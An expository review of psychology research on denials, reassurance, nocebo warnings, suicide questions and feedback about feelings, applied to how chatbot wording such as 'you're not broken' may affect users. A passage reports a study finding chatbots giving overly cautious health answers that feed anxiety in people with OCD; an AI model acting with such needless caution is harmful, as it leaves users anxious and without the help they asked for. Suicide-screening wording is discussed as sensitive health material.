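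The philosopher Paul Grice explained such inferences by treating conversation as cooperative. Listeners assume that speakers try to be relevant and have evidence for what they say. If a remark seems pointless, listeners look for a reason the speaker might have had for making it. For a denial, the obvious reason is that the denied idea was a real possibility.

The same reasoning can make a question informative. In *Where Leading Questions Can Lead*, Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982) recorded interviews in which a woman answered questions meant to bring out either extroversion ("What would you do to liven up a party?") or introversion ("When have you felt left out?"). Listeners who heard only the questions rated her extroversion 4.98 on a seven-point scale after the extrovert questions and 3.77 after the introvert ones, while people who heard neither rated it 4.40. The listeners recognized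 that the questions were biased but apparently assumed that the interviewer had some reason to ask them.

In a further experiment, the researchers told listeners that the interviewer had picked the questions at random from a fishbowl. Listeners who heard only the questions then stopped drawing conclusions from them, since a random question reveals nothing about the person answering. A chatbot's stock phrase reveals just as little about the user, but users can dismiss it for that reason only if they know it is a stock phrase.

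The listeners were also judging a stranger, while a chatbot's user has a lifetime of evidence about themselves. Swann and colleagues mention an interviewer who asked a very introverted person how they livened up parties. The person replied that they had never been to one. A user who feels fine may reject the premise of "you're not broken" just as easily.

Suppose someone writes, "I keep hearing my neighbor's music when it's off. Am I going crazy?" and the chatbot answers, "You're not crazy." The denial might be false or premature, but it responds to a doubt the person had already raised, so it doesn't imply that the chatbot saw signs that they were crazy.

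Suppose another person asks how to soundproof a bedroom and gets the same answer. They have to work out why the chatbot said it. Perhaps something in their message sounded crazy, perhaps many people who ask about soundproofing have worried about this, or perhaps the chatbot says it to everyone. If they think the chatbot is somewhat skilled at reading people, the first explanation is a natural one. They might then reread their message for signs of madness, which they would not have done if the chatbot had just recommended heavy curtains.

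OpenAI's sample conversation about the hovering aircraft is an in-between case. The user had not used the word "crazy," but most people who report that something is stealing their thoughts can guess what others might think, so telling them they aren't crazy would not seem unprompted. The effect of a denial depends on whether the user was already wondering about the idea, which a chatbot often can't tell from a short message.

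### When people handle denials easily

People routinely understand denials without trouble, and several lines of research suggest that the denied idea often fades quickly. Weil and colleagues describe work showing that after one to one and a half seconds, people treat a true denial much like a true assertion, which means they have moved on from the denied idea to the intended meaning. In a suitable context, the denial may cause no difficulty. "Cars have no wings" is odd on its own but sensible as a reply to someone who has mentioned flying cars.

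Research on brain activity is less consistent. The N400, a brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word, is usually larger when the word is unexpected. In several studies it hardly changed when a sentence contained "not," as though the brain had not yet taken the negation into account. Other studies found that it did change when the context made the denial natural. The University of Delaware's *Informative Use of Negation* reports an experiment in which people guessed the meanings of invented words and sometimes read a useful correction, such as "A crilge is not a fish." The response still did not reflect the "not." However, these results concern only the first half-second, and people can process a negation slowly and still get it right.

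Denials can also weaken an idea. After people read that someone bakes "no bread," they respond to the word "bread" more slowly than after reading that the person bakes "some bread." In the Hebrew experiments too, denying a trait probably made it less active than asserting it would have, but still left it more active than ideas with the opposite meaning when the trait had no obvious opposite.

Mayo, Schul and Rosenthal found a related effect on memory in *If You Negate, You May Forget* (2014). They showed students a video tour of an apartment and then asked about the objects in it. Some questions described an object correctly, while others got a detail wrong, such as the color of the bedroom carpet, so the right answer was "no." Twenty minutes later, the students had forgotten 12% of the objects they had correctly answered "no" about, compared with 6% of those they had correctly answered "yes"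 about.

The students forgot the carpet, which was really there, not the false color. Saying "no" still left them with a better memory of the object than if nobody had asked about it. The experiment therefore shows that denying an idea strengthens memory less than affirming it does, not that denial erases the idea. It also suggests that it matters whether the denied thing exists, since denying that a real carpet is yellow can make people forget the carpet, even though denying an absent hat rack can create a false memory of one.

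An explicit "not" can also help people arrive at the truth. Weil and colleagues compared "honey is made by butterflies," which nearly everyone knows is false, with "honey is not made by butterflies." Across five experiments, the true idea (bees) was stronger in memory relative to the false one (butterflies) after the denial than after the false statement. The denial seems to help people who already know the right answer by prompting them to think of it.

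Even if a denial activates an idea, understanding a sentence may not require believing it. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert argued that people initially accept whatever they understand and reject it only with further effort, a view he traced to Spinoza. Hasson (2005) tested this by asking people to read statements, then decide whether strings of letters were words. People were faster to recognize words implied by a statement when they knew the statement was true than when they knew it was false or didn't know either way. If people believed every statement by default, statements of unknown truth should have sped up recognition as much as true ones. Hasson also found that people were less likely to treat a false statement as true if they learned something useful from knowing it was false, which resembles the advantage of words with a clear opposite.

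Most of this research used ordinary volunteers, but Weil and colleagues cite an experiment in which chronically depressed people held on to denied negative ideas more strongly than denied positive ones. If that is a general tendency, "you're not broken" could leave the word "broken" most active in the minds of some of the people the reassurance is meant to comfort.

### Corrections that repeat a myth

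Fact-checking would be hopeless if denying claims generally made people believe them, and for a time many people thought it might be. In 2005, Ian Skurnik and colleagues reported that repeatedly telling older adults a claim was false helped at first, but made them more likely to remember it as true three days later. In 2007, *Hit or Myth* in the magazine Reason covered a report that debunkers reinforce the myths they attack. It cited the 2004 experiments by Mayo and colleagues, although these tested memory for descriptions of fictional people, not belief in myths.

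In 2010 the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler found that some conservatives became more convinced that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction after reading a correction saying it had none. Researchers called this a backfire effect. The conservatives may have been defending their side, whereas Skurnik's older adults seemed to lose track of whether a familiar claim was true.

Later studies have rarely found either kind of backfire. In 2019, Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter reported almost no sign of it after testing corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 people. In 2020, Ullrich Ecker, Stephan Lewandowsky and Matthew Chadwick reported on corrections of claims that people had never heard before, where repeating the claim should be most likely to make people believe it. Across three experiments with 1,718 people, those who read a correction were no more likely to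 hold the false belief a week later than those who had never seen the claim.

That is probably the best evidence against the strongest worry about "you're not broken," since the people in these experiments also first encountered an idea in a denial. But the comparison is imperfect, because a fact-check explains that a claim is circulating and why it is wrong, so readers don't need to wonder why anyone brought it up. They also have no particular reason to take a claim about something like a food additive as a hint about themselves.

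A correction can fail without backfiring. The maker of Listerine mouthwash advertised for years that it helped with colds, then had to run advertisements saying that it didn't. Lewandowsky, Ecker and colleagues (2012) report that 42% of Listerine users continued to think the company promoted it as a cold remedy. These people kept a belief they already held, so the figure doesn't suggest that the corrections led anyone else to adopt it.

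An alternative explanation can make a denial more effective. Nyhan and Reifler (2015) describe an experiment in which people read about a fictional politician who suddenly resigned. Those who read innuendo linking the resignation to a scandal thought less of the politician. Giving readers another reason for the resignation repaired more of the damage than denying the scandal did, even though the denial came with strong evidence. Readers who saw only the denial still had no explanation for the resignation other than the scandal.

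### "You're not broken, and it's not just you"

These experiments used strangers, houses, headlines and myths, and their results may not hold for a chatbot talking to its user. Any conclusion drawn from them about GPT-5.2 Instant's reply to the San Francisco user is therefore an inference, and it depends on which account one accepts.

On the schema-plus-tag model, the effect depends largely on whether "broken" has a ready opposite. For a machine the opposite is "working," but for a person it might be "whole," "fine," "healthy" or "fixed." If no single word comes to mind, the user would think of brokenness, understand that it doesn't apply to them, and perhaps remember a week later only that the chatbot mentioned being broken. The risk would be small at first and grow as the memory faded. On the fusion model, the user would store the remark as something like "I'm fine," so forgetting its exact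 words would do no harm.

The conversational account instead predicts that the user would wonder right away what had prompted the remark. The effect would be strongest for someone who had not been worried and thought the chatbot perceptive, and it would mostly vanish if the user learned that ChatGPT says this to everybody. Rewording the denial as "you're fine" would remove the "not" but might not help, because an unprompted "you're fine" also suggests there was some doubt.

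"It's not just you" is probably less risky because it offers a clear alternative, that other people have the same trouble, and the reply goes on to explain why dating in the city is hard. This gives the user another explanation for their lack of success, much as readers had another reason for the politician's resignation. But "just" can mean either that other people share the problem or that the user is only part of the cause, and later in the reply GPT-5.2 Instant does suggest that the user may be attracting the wrong people.

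Judging by the research on corrections, few users will come to believe they are broken because of a single denial. For someone who feels well and is reading quickly, no change in belief seems the most likely outcome. The denial could still bring up a harsh word the user had not been thinking about and make them briefly consider whether it fits. For someone who had privately feared being broken, the denial answers a real question, and whether this reassurance eases the fear depends on more than how people process "not."

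An experiment could distinguish these accounts by giving people who ask a chatbot about dating replies that are identical except for the opening, which would be "you're not broken," "you're fine" or nothing. Some participants would be told that the chatbot opens every reply the same way. If people forget the "not," only "you're not broken" should harm how they see themselves, and the harm should be greater after a week than on the same day. If they instead infer that the chatbot had a reason to reassure them, both reassurances should do harm immediately, except among participants who were told that the opening is standard.

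## When naming a problem makes it worse, and when it does not

Doctors and nurses often have to choose between warning a patient, reassuring them and saying nothing. Studies of these choices suggest when a chatbot might make a problem worse by mentioning it. Describing pain in advance can make a procedure hurt more, but asking people whether they are thinking of suicide does not generally seem to make them suicidal.

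### How expecting a symptom can bring it on

A nocebo effect is a symptom or discomfort that people feel, or feel more strongly, because they expect it. Xanthos (2026), in *Diagnostic Communication and the Care That Follows*, describes a trial of 60 people who had stopped taking statins, which lower cholesterol, because of side effects. Over a year they spent some periods on a statin, some on a placebo and some on no tablets, in random order. Their symptoms averaged 16.3 out of 100 on the statin, 15.4 on the placebo and 8.0 on nothing, so taking a tablet seems to have bothered them more than the drug inside it. (They knew when they weren't taking tablets, which may have lowered the last figure, and 11 of them didn't finish the year.)

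Someone who expects a tablet to cause sore muscles may notice aches they would usually ignore and blame the tablet for them, and worrying can make the aches feel worse. Expectation may also affect how the nervous system handles pain. Xanthos cites an experiment in which researchers used an inert cream to make people expect more pain. The same heat then hurt more and caused more activity in the part of the spinal cord that receives pain signals, which is hard to explain as participants reporting what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

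Kunkel, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Nocebo effects are stronger and more persistent than placebo effects*, tested how long such effects last. They attached a fake nerve stimulator to the arms of 104 healthy volunteers and told them it could ease or worsen the pain from a hot device on the skin. To make this convincing, they secretly lowered the heat for the "better" setting and raised it for the "worse" one. They then used the same heat for every setting. Volunteers rated the pain 11.3 points higher on a 100-point scale with the "worse" setting than with a neutral one, but only 4.2 points lower with the "better" setting. A week later the differences were 8.9 and 4.6 points.

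The nocebo effect on the first day was larger in people who thought the experimenter was competent, as one would expect if perceived authority strengthens a suggestion. But together, the factors in that analysis explained only about 11% of the variation between people.

Words alone can increase pain, even though a chatbot can't secretly turn up the heat as an experimenter can. Xanthos cites a review of experiments with healthy people in which suggestion alone increased pain by 0.63 standard deviations, compared with 0.71 for suggestion combined with training like Kunkel's. In *The role of learning in nocebo and placebo effects*, suggestion alone led people to feel a touch as painful. *Trait responsiveness to verbal suggestions predicts nocebo responding* (Stein, Heller and colleagues, 2024) combined earlier studies and found stronger nocebo responses in more suggestible people. Another analysis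 found stronger effects in people who were anxious at the time, though not clearly in those who were anxious by nature.

Similarly, a tired user who is told "You seem burnt out" might notice every yawn and count it as a symptom. But most of these experiments measured pain shortly after the suggestion, and it is unclear whether a condition like burnout, which develops over months, responds the same way.

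### What staff say before a painful moment

In *Can words hurt?* (2005), the radiologist Elvira Lang and her colleagues reviewed 159 videos of procedures guided by medical imaging. They noted when staff warned patients of something painful or unpleasant, or sympathized in such terms afterwards. Patients rated their pain and anxiety from 0 to 10, and those who heard a warning reported more of both than those who didn't. Such sympathy was followed by more anxiety, but not more pain.

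The videos came from a randomized trial of relaxation through self-hypnosis, but the trial did not randomize the warnings. Staff may say "this is going to burn" mainly before the worst moments, or to patients who already look frightened. Either habit would produce the same pattern even if the warnings had no effect. The finding on sympathy has a similar weakness, because people tend to sympathize with someone who seems upset.

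A 2010 experiment in the journal *Anesthesia & Analgesia* avoided this problem. Dirk Varelmann and his colleagues studied 140 pregnant women who were about to have an epidural or spinal anesthetic, which begins with an injection to numb the skin. They told some, chosen at random, that the injection would numb the area and that they would be comfortable. They told the others to expect a big bee sting and said this was the worst part of the procedure. The median pain rating was 3 out of 10 for women who heard the gentler description and 5 for those who heard the harsher one.

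Both groups had the same injection, so the difference probably came from what the staff said or how they said it. Without a group that heard nothing, the experiment can't show whether the harsh words increased the pain or the gentle ones reduced it. In the gentle version, the staff also reassured people by promising comfort without mentioning pain, so the result is evidence against describing the harm but not against reassuring people.

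Milder warnings may have no effect. In a randomized pilot study of blood draws, patients who heard the phrase "sharp scratch" felt no more pain than those who heard a different cue.

Zech, Seemann and colleagues (2019) compared a wider range of phrases in *Nocebo Effects on Muscular Performance*. They asked 46 volunteers to imagine being in the hospital, said a phrase to them, and measured how hard the volunteers could pull upward with an outstretched arm.

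| What the volunteers heard | Median strength, compared with usual |
|---|---|
| "You don't need to be afraid. Don't worry." | 98% |
| A list of words including "pain," "death" and "nausea" | 102% |
| A request to report pain, and "Do you feel nauseous?" | 91% |
| An offer to make them more comfortable, and "Do you feel okay?" | 98% |
| The risks of a catheter for pain relief | 92% |
| The same risks, along with the benefits | 96% |

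Only the question about nausea and the risks presented alone clearly weakened people, and the question did so without asserting that anything was wrong. Unpleasant words did no measurable harm by themselves. Neither did "don't worry," which is weak evidence that "you're not broken" is harmless too.

These results need some caution. The same person tested everyone and spoke the phrases aloud, so she may have said the unpleasant ones differently. The researchers alternated the phrases they expected to be harmful with harmless ones instead of fully randomizing the order. Arm strength is also an indirect measure of how someone feels.

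### Reassuring children

Some of the best-known evidence against reassurance comes from research on children. In *Can reassurance hurt?*, Zhou and Humphris (2014) describe their analysis of 270 videos of preschool children having fluoride varnish put on their teeth, which isn't usually painful. Dental nurses said things like "Don't worry. It won't hurt" and "It's easy-peasy. It tastes like bananas." Children showed more than twice as much distress, such as crying or shaking their heads, when nurses reassured them this way as when nurses gave instructions or praise. Holding a child's hand was not linked to greater distress.

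There are at least three possible reasons. Reassurance may warn the child that something unpleasant is coming. Adults may reassure a child who already looks frightened, and the attention may then encourage more crying. Or reassurance may let the child express feelings they were holding back, in which case more crying wouldn't mean more fear.

Videos can't easily separate these explanations. A nurse who speaks before the child cries may already have noticed a trembling lip. Zhou and Humphris found that reassurance late in the procedure was less often linked with distress, and they recommend waiting. But a child also has less left to fear near the end. How often the nurses reassured a child made no difference, which is a little surprising if reassurance itself causes distress.

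To test whether reassurance causes distress, researchers have to control who gets reassured. In an experiment reported in 2000, Manimala, Blount and Cohen trained some parents to reassure their children during vaccinations and others to distract them. The reassured children were more distressed, but distraction may have helped the other children, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that reassurance did harm.

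The content of the reassurance may also matter. Zhou and Humphris distinguish offering comfort from giving information, and describe a theory that comfort calms people briefly while information changes their beliefs for longer. In one study of children with cancer, doctors tended to combine comfort with announcements of what was about to happen, and children whose doctors did this more were less distressed. But the information has to address what the person fears. Someone who feels sick and secretly suspects stomach cancer won't get much relief from hearing that nausea is common. The dental nurses' remark about bananas also gave information, and it didn't prevent the link with distress.

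A chatbot that tells an adult to "take a breath" may also suggest that there is something to worry about. But adults can judge their own situation better than a four-year-old in a dentist's chair, and most of them are not about to undergo a procedure.

### Reassurance that wears off

For people with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), which involves unwanted, recurring thoughts and repeated attempts to relieve them, reassurance can be a problem even when it works. Someone might ask their partner whether the stove is off, hear that it is, and feel better. The relief makes them more likely to ask next time, and they don't learn that the anxiety would have faded without an answer. Soon they begin to doubt the answer, wondering whether their partner wasn't paying attention or looked at the wrong burner, and they ask again. People with health anxiety can get into the same cycle over a headache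 or a mole.

Exposure and response prevention, a standard treatment for OCD, helps people face what they fear without performing their usual ritual, which may include asking for reassurance. A therapist might therefore decline to answer a question that a friend would answer out of kindness.

Reassurance has limits in ordinary medicine too. Zhou and Humphris cite research suggesting that it may help people who worry little but not those who are very anxious. Xanthos describes a review of 14 trials in which medical tests did not clearly reduce worry about illness among 3,828 patients at low risk of serious disease.

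A chatbot could make the cycle easier to continue because it will answer the same question at any hour, as often as the user asks. In Spichak, *How Does That Large Language Model Make You Feel?* (2026), Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth College warns that chatbots may reinforce reassurance-seeking in people with OCD. This is expert opinion, and Jacobson isn't a neutral judge of general-purpose chatbots because he has developed a specialized therapy chatbot.

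Guo, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that overly cautious answers are also harmful. If someone asks about a tiny health risk and the chatbot tells them to watch for symptoms, it gives them something new to check. Recommending a doctor they don't need may persuade them that the danger is real. The researchers asked three chatbots 21 questions based on the worries of two team members who have or have had OCD, and found varying degrees of excessive caution.

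Guo and colleagues' test was small, and a second person rated only 10 of the replies. The two raters agreed no more often than chance on whether a reply encouraged "what if" thinking. No one measured how the replies affected people with OCD. Guo and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people with high health anxiety felt more anxious after checking symptoms online, while people with low health anxiety felt relieved. The same reply could therefore help one user and upset another.

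*The "Are You OK?" Paradox* (O'Brien and Donnell, 2026) describes a similar cycle between dental patients and staff. A patient looks uncomfortable, so the dentist asks if they are OK. The question draws attention to the discomfort, the patient looks worse, and the dentist asks again. The review covers 111 publications, but it did not assess their quality, and few of the studies observed communication in real appointments. The cycle is plausible, but the review doesn't show how often it happens.

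### Asking about suicide

The evidence mostly suggests that asking people about suicide is not dangerous, though many clinicians have feared that it is. This is a reason to doubt that mentioning a problem generally makes it worse.

*Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?* (2014) reviewed research and found no study with a statistically significant increase in suicidal thoughts among people who were asked about suicide. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2018) combined 13 articles and also found no significant harm. *What's the harm in asking?* pooled eight studies that compared people who answered questions about suicide or self-harm with people who didn't. It found no significant effect on suicidal thoughts or behavior, self-harm or distress, but called for more high-quality randomized trials before ruling out harm. These reviews probably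 share many studies, so they are not independent confirmations.

Asking about suicide may even help slightly. *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide* (Blades, Stritzke and colleagues, 2018) combined 18 studies and found that suicidal thoughts fell by about an eighth of a standard deviation after people encountered questions or other material about suicide. The fall was nearly twice as large in adolescents as in adults. Some of this drop may have happened anyway, since people who join a study at a bad time often improve.

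A randomized trial in high schools, *Evaluating iatrogenic risk of youth suicide screening programs* (2005), gives better evidence of cause and effect. High-risk students who were asked about suicide were less distressed and had fewer suicidal thoughts than those who were not. *Asking preadolescents about suicide* followed 194 children aged 8 to 12 and found no link between repeated screening and increased risk over 12 months.

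A few people can be harmed even when the average effect is near zero. Spangenberg, Spahn and colleagues (2026), in *Qualitative content analysis of reactivity effects and feasibility of ecological momentary assessments*, interviewed 16 people who had left a psychiatric hospital after a suicide attempt or crisis. An app had prompted them up to about 300 times over seven months to rate statements such as "I wish I was dead." Some said the prompts had occasionally triggered or intensified suicidal thoughts, though none described a prompt leading to suicidal action. The researchers also cite an earlier study in which 18% of participants said such prompts had intensified their suicidal thoughts.

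Spangenberg and colleagues chose interviewees with varied experiences, so their interviews can't show how common this is. They also interviewed only people they could reach for a follow-up, so they may have missed those who found the prompts most upsetting. In *Effects of frequent assessments on the severity of suicidal thoughts*, frequent questions did not worsen suicidal thoughts overall, but a few patients again gave negative feedback.

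The wording of a question can also change the answer. In *How do healthcare professionals interview patients to assess suicide risk?*, McCabe, Sterno and colleagues (2017) analyzed 83 questions about suicidal thoughts in British psychiatric appointments. Three-quarters invited the answer "no," as in "You don't have thoughts of harming yourself?" Patients answered "no" to 66% of these questions and "yes" to 10%. When the question invited a "yes," as in "Do you feel life is not worth living?", 43% said "no" and 38% said "yes." Other patients gave a longer account of how they felt.

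The psychiatrists chose the wording themselves, so they may have used the second kind of question when a patient seemed more suicidal. McCabe and colleagues found no clear sign of this in the patients' symptom ratings, although they had few cases to compare. A randomized trial in ordinary medical appointments also suggests that wording matters. Doctors who asked whether patients had "some" other concerns heard about more concerns than doctors who asked about "any".

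A chatbot that asks "you're not thinking of hurting yourself, are you?" may get a reassuring answer from someone who is. Saying "yes" to that question is harder than saying "yes" to a neutral one, because the user has to contradict the chatbot.

### Putting a feeling into words

Naming a feeling can weaken it. In a 2007 brain-imaging study, Matthew Lieberman and his colleagues showed people pictures of emotional faces. The amygdala, a region involved in responding to threats, was less active when participants chose a word for the emotion, such as "angry," than when they chose a name that fitted the pictured person's gender.

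In 2012, Katharina Kircanski, Lieberman and Michelle Craske tested the idea on 88 people who were afraid of spiders by having them repeatedly face a live tarantula. One group described the spider and how afraid they were. Another described it in a way meant to make it less threatening, for example by saying it wasn't dangerous. A third group talked about something unrelated, and a fourth said nothing. A week later, the people who had named their fear sweated less near a tarantula than the other groups, but they did not report less fear.

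Naming a feeling can also make it harder to manage. In 2021, Erik Nook, Ajay Satpute and Kevin Ochsner reported that people who named their emotion before trying to reinterpret or accept it felt worse afterward than people who had not named it first. The researchers suggested that naming a feeling may make it seem more fixed.

In the spider experiment, people described a fear they knew they had, in their own words. A user who types "I'm exhausted and I dread Mondays" is doing something similar. If the chatbot says "you sound burnt out," the user still has to decide whether the description fits, and the experiments don't show that hearing someone else's guess has the same benefit. A wrong guess might replace a more accurate word the user was about to find.

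### Why some remarks hurt and others don't

A question leaves people to compare an idea with how they feel, while an assertion gives them the answer. This may be one reason that questions about suicide do little harm on average, while women told to expect a bee sting reported more pain than women told they would be comfortable. But asking isn't always harmless, since the question about nausea weakened people in Zech and colleagues' experiment.

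Whether naming a problem makes it worse may depend on what people find when they look for the symptom. Almost anyone who pays attention to their stomach can notice something a little like nausea, but few people who are not suicidal will discover a wish to die just because someone asked. Tiredness and low mood are more like nausea. If this explanation is right, the research on suicide doesn't show that asking "are you burnt out?" is equally safe. *Multidisciplinary perspectives on personalised prevention in youth mental health* (2025) raises a related concern that repeatedly asking smokers about their urge to smoke may make them smoke more.

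The effect also depends on whether the person has already raised the problem. An unprompted remark can introduce a worry they didn't have. When someone asks for reassurance, the worry is already there, but reassuring them can keep it going, as it does in OCD. Waiting for the user to ask therefore doesn't alone make a chatbot's reassurance safe.

An accurate warning can still increase pain by making someone expect it, and many of the warnings in *Can words hurt?* were presumably accurate. *Nocebo effects in long-term health conditions* (2026) describes men starting the drug silodosin who were more likely to report reduced semen if their doctors had told them about possible sexual side effects. But it also describes psychiatric outpatients who had fewer side effects and were less likely to stop treatment if they had received detailed information about those effects. True information, unlike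 false information, can also be useful enough to justify some discomfort, for example by letting a patient refuse a drug or get help.

The bee sting example involved an exaggerated, unprompted assertion, while questions about suicide make no claim and often come in a study or appointment where people expect them. No study has varied all three factors at once, so it is hard to say which difference matters most.

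### How a chatbot could word its concern

Suppose a user says they have slept badly for a month and asks for help planning their work. The chatbot might respond in several ways.

| Possible wording | What the closest evidence suggests |
|---|---|
| "You seem burnt out." | Suggestion can worsen pain, but its effect on burnout is unknown |
| "Are you burnt out?" | Suicide questions are safe on average, but a question about nausea weakened volunteers |
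| "You're not burnt out, are you?" | Negative questions may discourage people from admitting a problem |
| "Don't worry, you're fine." | It had no clear effect on adults' strength, but reassurance can feed OCD and health anxiety |
| "How has the month been for you?" | It lets the user name the feeling, but they may not mention a serious problem |
| "A month of bad sleep is worth raising with a doctor, who may be able to help." | Describing benefits along with risks prevented weakness in one experiment |

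The last two seem the best choices for this user. Asking how the month has been doesn't suggest an answer, and the remark about a doctor uses only what the user has said. The chatbot could also help with the work plan first, so its concern doesn't replace the help the user wanted.

If the user hints at suicide, the chatbot should ask directly, for example "Are you having thoughts of killing yourself?", because an open question is too easy to avoid. It should also avoid wording that invites a "no." This is the best-tested of these recommendations, but the tests used questionnaires and human interviewers. People may answer a chatbot more frankly because nobody is watching, or less frankly because they don't expect it to help.

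A user who asks the same question for the fifth time that day needs a different response. The chatbot could point out the repetition, ask how long the last answer helped, and suggest waiting before checking again. This approach follows from how therapists treat OCD, but it has not been tested as a chatbot policy. It could be dangerous if the user keeps asking about chest pain because the pain is getting worse, so the chatbot would first have to ask whether anything has changed.

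None of the studies that support these wordings measured their effects on people when a chatbot uses them. A trial could randomly assign the wordings to users who mention poor sleep, then ask those users about tiredness and worry that evening and a month later. It should also record how many users disclose a serious problem, since the gentlest wording might spare healthy people some worry but fail to reach someone who needs help.

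## How feedback about feelings and traits changes self-reports

Someone who hears "you seem burnt out" can compare the remark with their feelings only if they know what those feelings are. People often have to infer their feelings from indirect evidence, and they can get them wrong. *On Being 'Fitter, Happier, and More Productive'* (Hollis, 2018), a dissertation on devices that track emotion, describes an experiment in which people with a lot on their minds relied on gender stereotypes to recall how they had felt moments earlier. In another study, women looking back over a month relied on the common belief that periods and bad moods go together, though their daily records showed no link.

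If people use outside cues to read their own states, a chatbot's remark could become one of those cues.

### Inferring feelings from behavior

The psychologist Daryl Bem developed self-perception theory in the 1960s and early 1970s. It holds that people learn about their own attitudes and feelings partly as an observer would, by noticing what they do and in what circumstances. In one of his examples, a person asked whether they like brown bread replies that they must, because they are always eating it. Bem thought people do this mainly when their internal signals are weak or ambiguous, unlike the pain of a toothache.

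Bem used the theory to reinterpret a 1959 experiment in which Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith paid students to tell someone that a dull task was fun. Students who got $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than students who got $20. Festinger thought that lying for only $1 made students uncomfortable, and that they changed their opinion to relieve the discomfort. Bem suggested that they instead looked at what they had said, saw no large payment to explain it, and concluded that they must have liked the task.

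Later evidence favored Festinger in cases like this one. In 1974, Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper had students write essays against their own views after taking a pill that did nothing. Students who expected the pill to make them tense didn't change their views, apparently because they blamed the pill for their discomfort. If they had been inferring their views only from their behavior, their beliefs about the pill shouldn't have mattered. Zanna, Cooper and Russell Fazio later argued that Bem's theory works best when behavior is close to what the person already believes.

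Feedback also works best on people without firm views. In 1981, Shelly Chaiken and Mark Baldwin asked students about their environmental habits and varied the wording. Because it is easier to agree that one "occasionally" does something than that one "frequently" does it, the wording led some students to describe themselves as greener than others did. Only students with loosely formed attitudes then came to see themselves that way. A chatbot could have a similar effect by asking "do you sometimes feel drained?" Almost everyone can say yes, and a user who is unsure about their own state may then treat that answer as evidence of how they feel.

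### False heartbeats

In 1966, Stuart Valins tested whether false information about people's bodies could change their feelings. He showed male students ten slides of partly undressed women while playing sounds that he said were their own heartbeats. The sounds were actually recordings that changed speed during half of the slides. The students rated the women in those slides as more attractive than the others, and still preferred them about a month later, when they were asked again in a way that seemed unconnected with the experiment.

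At the time, a leading theory held that an emotion requires both a bodily reaction and an explanation for it. According to *Behavioral and Physiological Effects of False Heart Rate Feedback* (1972), Valins argued that believing one's heartbeat has changed is enough, even if it hasn't. A student who thought his heart had sped up would look for the reason in the picture and find something to like.

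There are two simpler explanations. One is a demand effect, since a man who hears his heart apparently race at a picture can easily guess what the experimenter expects him to say. The other is that a changing sound makes people look more closely at the picture. Parkinson and Colgan, in *False autonomic feedback*, played a tone that rose in pitch during half of a set of animal pictures, and told people either that it measured their skin or that it was just a sound. People generally found pleasant pictures more pleasant and unpleasant ones more unpleasant when the tone rose.

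*False physiological feedback and emotion* (Beck, Elliott and colleagues, 1988) reports four experiments that tested whether demand was responsible. The effect appeared even when feedback lasted only five seconds, which earlier researchers had considered too short for people to search a picture for reasons. It also appeared under many of the 17 combinations of instructions, pictures and feedback tested, which included tourist scenes and false information about blinking. These results make the effect look robust, but they also count against Valins's explanation, because few people would take a blink as a sign of strong feeling.

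False feedback has been less reliable at changing behavior. Valins and Alice Ray reported in 1967 that people were more willing to approach a snake after hearing fake, calm heartbeats while looking at pictures of snakes. *Cognitive desensitization and avoidance behavior* partly repeated their work, adding a group who heard that snakes affected them and a group who got no treatment. The groups did not differ significantly on any measure of fear. This may be because people who are afraid of snakes usually know it already, whereas a student may have no firm opinion about which of ten strangers is the most attractive.

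### The same reading with two meanings

Hollis and her colleagues ran a more modern version with a real sensor. In *On Being Told How We Feel* (2018), 64 people received feedback based on their skin conductance, which rises when they sweat slightly. Sweating shows that the body is aroused, but excitement and dread can produce the same reading. The researchers told one group that the feedback showed when they were "alert and engaged," told another that it showed when they were "stressed," and gave a third no interpretation.

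Hollis developed the equipment through this earlier work and describes it in her dissertation. People pinch a small sensor between thumb and forefinger, and a smartwatch vibrates when their skin conductance rises. In the earlier study, people worked on abstract reasoning problems, which Hollis later replaced with a math test because she wanted a harder task.

Participants reported more stress with the negative description and less with the positive one, according to the summary in *The Data-Expectation Gap* (Dritsa and Houben, 2025). They had ways of testing whether the system was right but deferred to it anyway. Some overrode their own judgment because they believed the device had "privileged information" about their emotions.

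In a separate survey of 188 people, many expected such devices to measure their emotions objectively, which suggests that this belief is common. Of those who wanted a mood tracker, 63% mainly wanted to understand themselves better or to see how their moods related to other things. One wrote that they sometimes couldn't tell what they were feeling, and another hoped that a device could reveal "an emotion I don't know that I am feeling." People who use a tracker to find out what they feel will have trouble noticing when it is wrong.

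The experiment is good evidence that an interpretation can change what people report, because the groups differed only in what they heard about the readings. But each group had only about 21 people, and it is hard to rule out that participants gave the answers they thought were expected when researchers told them a vibration meant stress and then asked how stressed they felt. The stress may also have been real, since a watch that keeps signaling stress during a test could make the wearer anxious. Hollis cites an earlier study in which people who got feedback about their stress reported more stress than people who got no feedback. Feedback can also calm people, as in an experiment mentioned by Dritsa and Houben in which false feedback indicating a slow heart rate reduced anxiety during a stressful task.

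In her dissertation, Hollis tested whether a tracker's stated purpose affects users' well-being. During the math test, she told some people that the vibrating watch was meant to reduce their stress, told others that it was meant to give them accurate self-knowledge, and gave the rest either a breathing exercise or no stated goal. Well-being did not differ significantly between these groups, or between groups who used a mood-tracking app with different stated goals for 21 days. But everyone in the math experiment had heard that a vibration meant stress, so changing the purpose of the feedback may matter less than changing what people are told it means about them.

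### An emotion meter that was random

In *Dice in the Black Box*, Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2018) asked 12 people to write about three events from the past three days that had affected them emotionally. As they typed, a gauge on the screen supposedly showed how positive or negative their writing was. It actually moved up or down at random with each word longer than four letters, drifting slowly in one direction overall. Because it skipped short words like "the", it seemed to ignore uninformative ones.

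The meter's median accuracy rating was 5 ("slightly accurate") on a scale from 1 (very inaccurate) to 7 (very accurate). Nearly twice as many people rated it accurate as rated it inaccurate.

Some participants tried to test the meter. One typed "father" and then "trust," saw the meter rise both times, and decided it understood that family and trust were good. Others excused its mistakes. One wrote, "I did not give it enough to work with." Another called the meter somewhat inaccurate because one of their three events had been negative, but then decided "it was rather accurate" because the other two were very positive.

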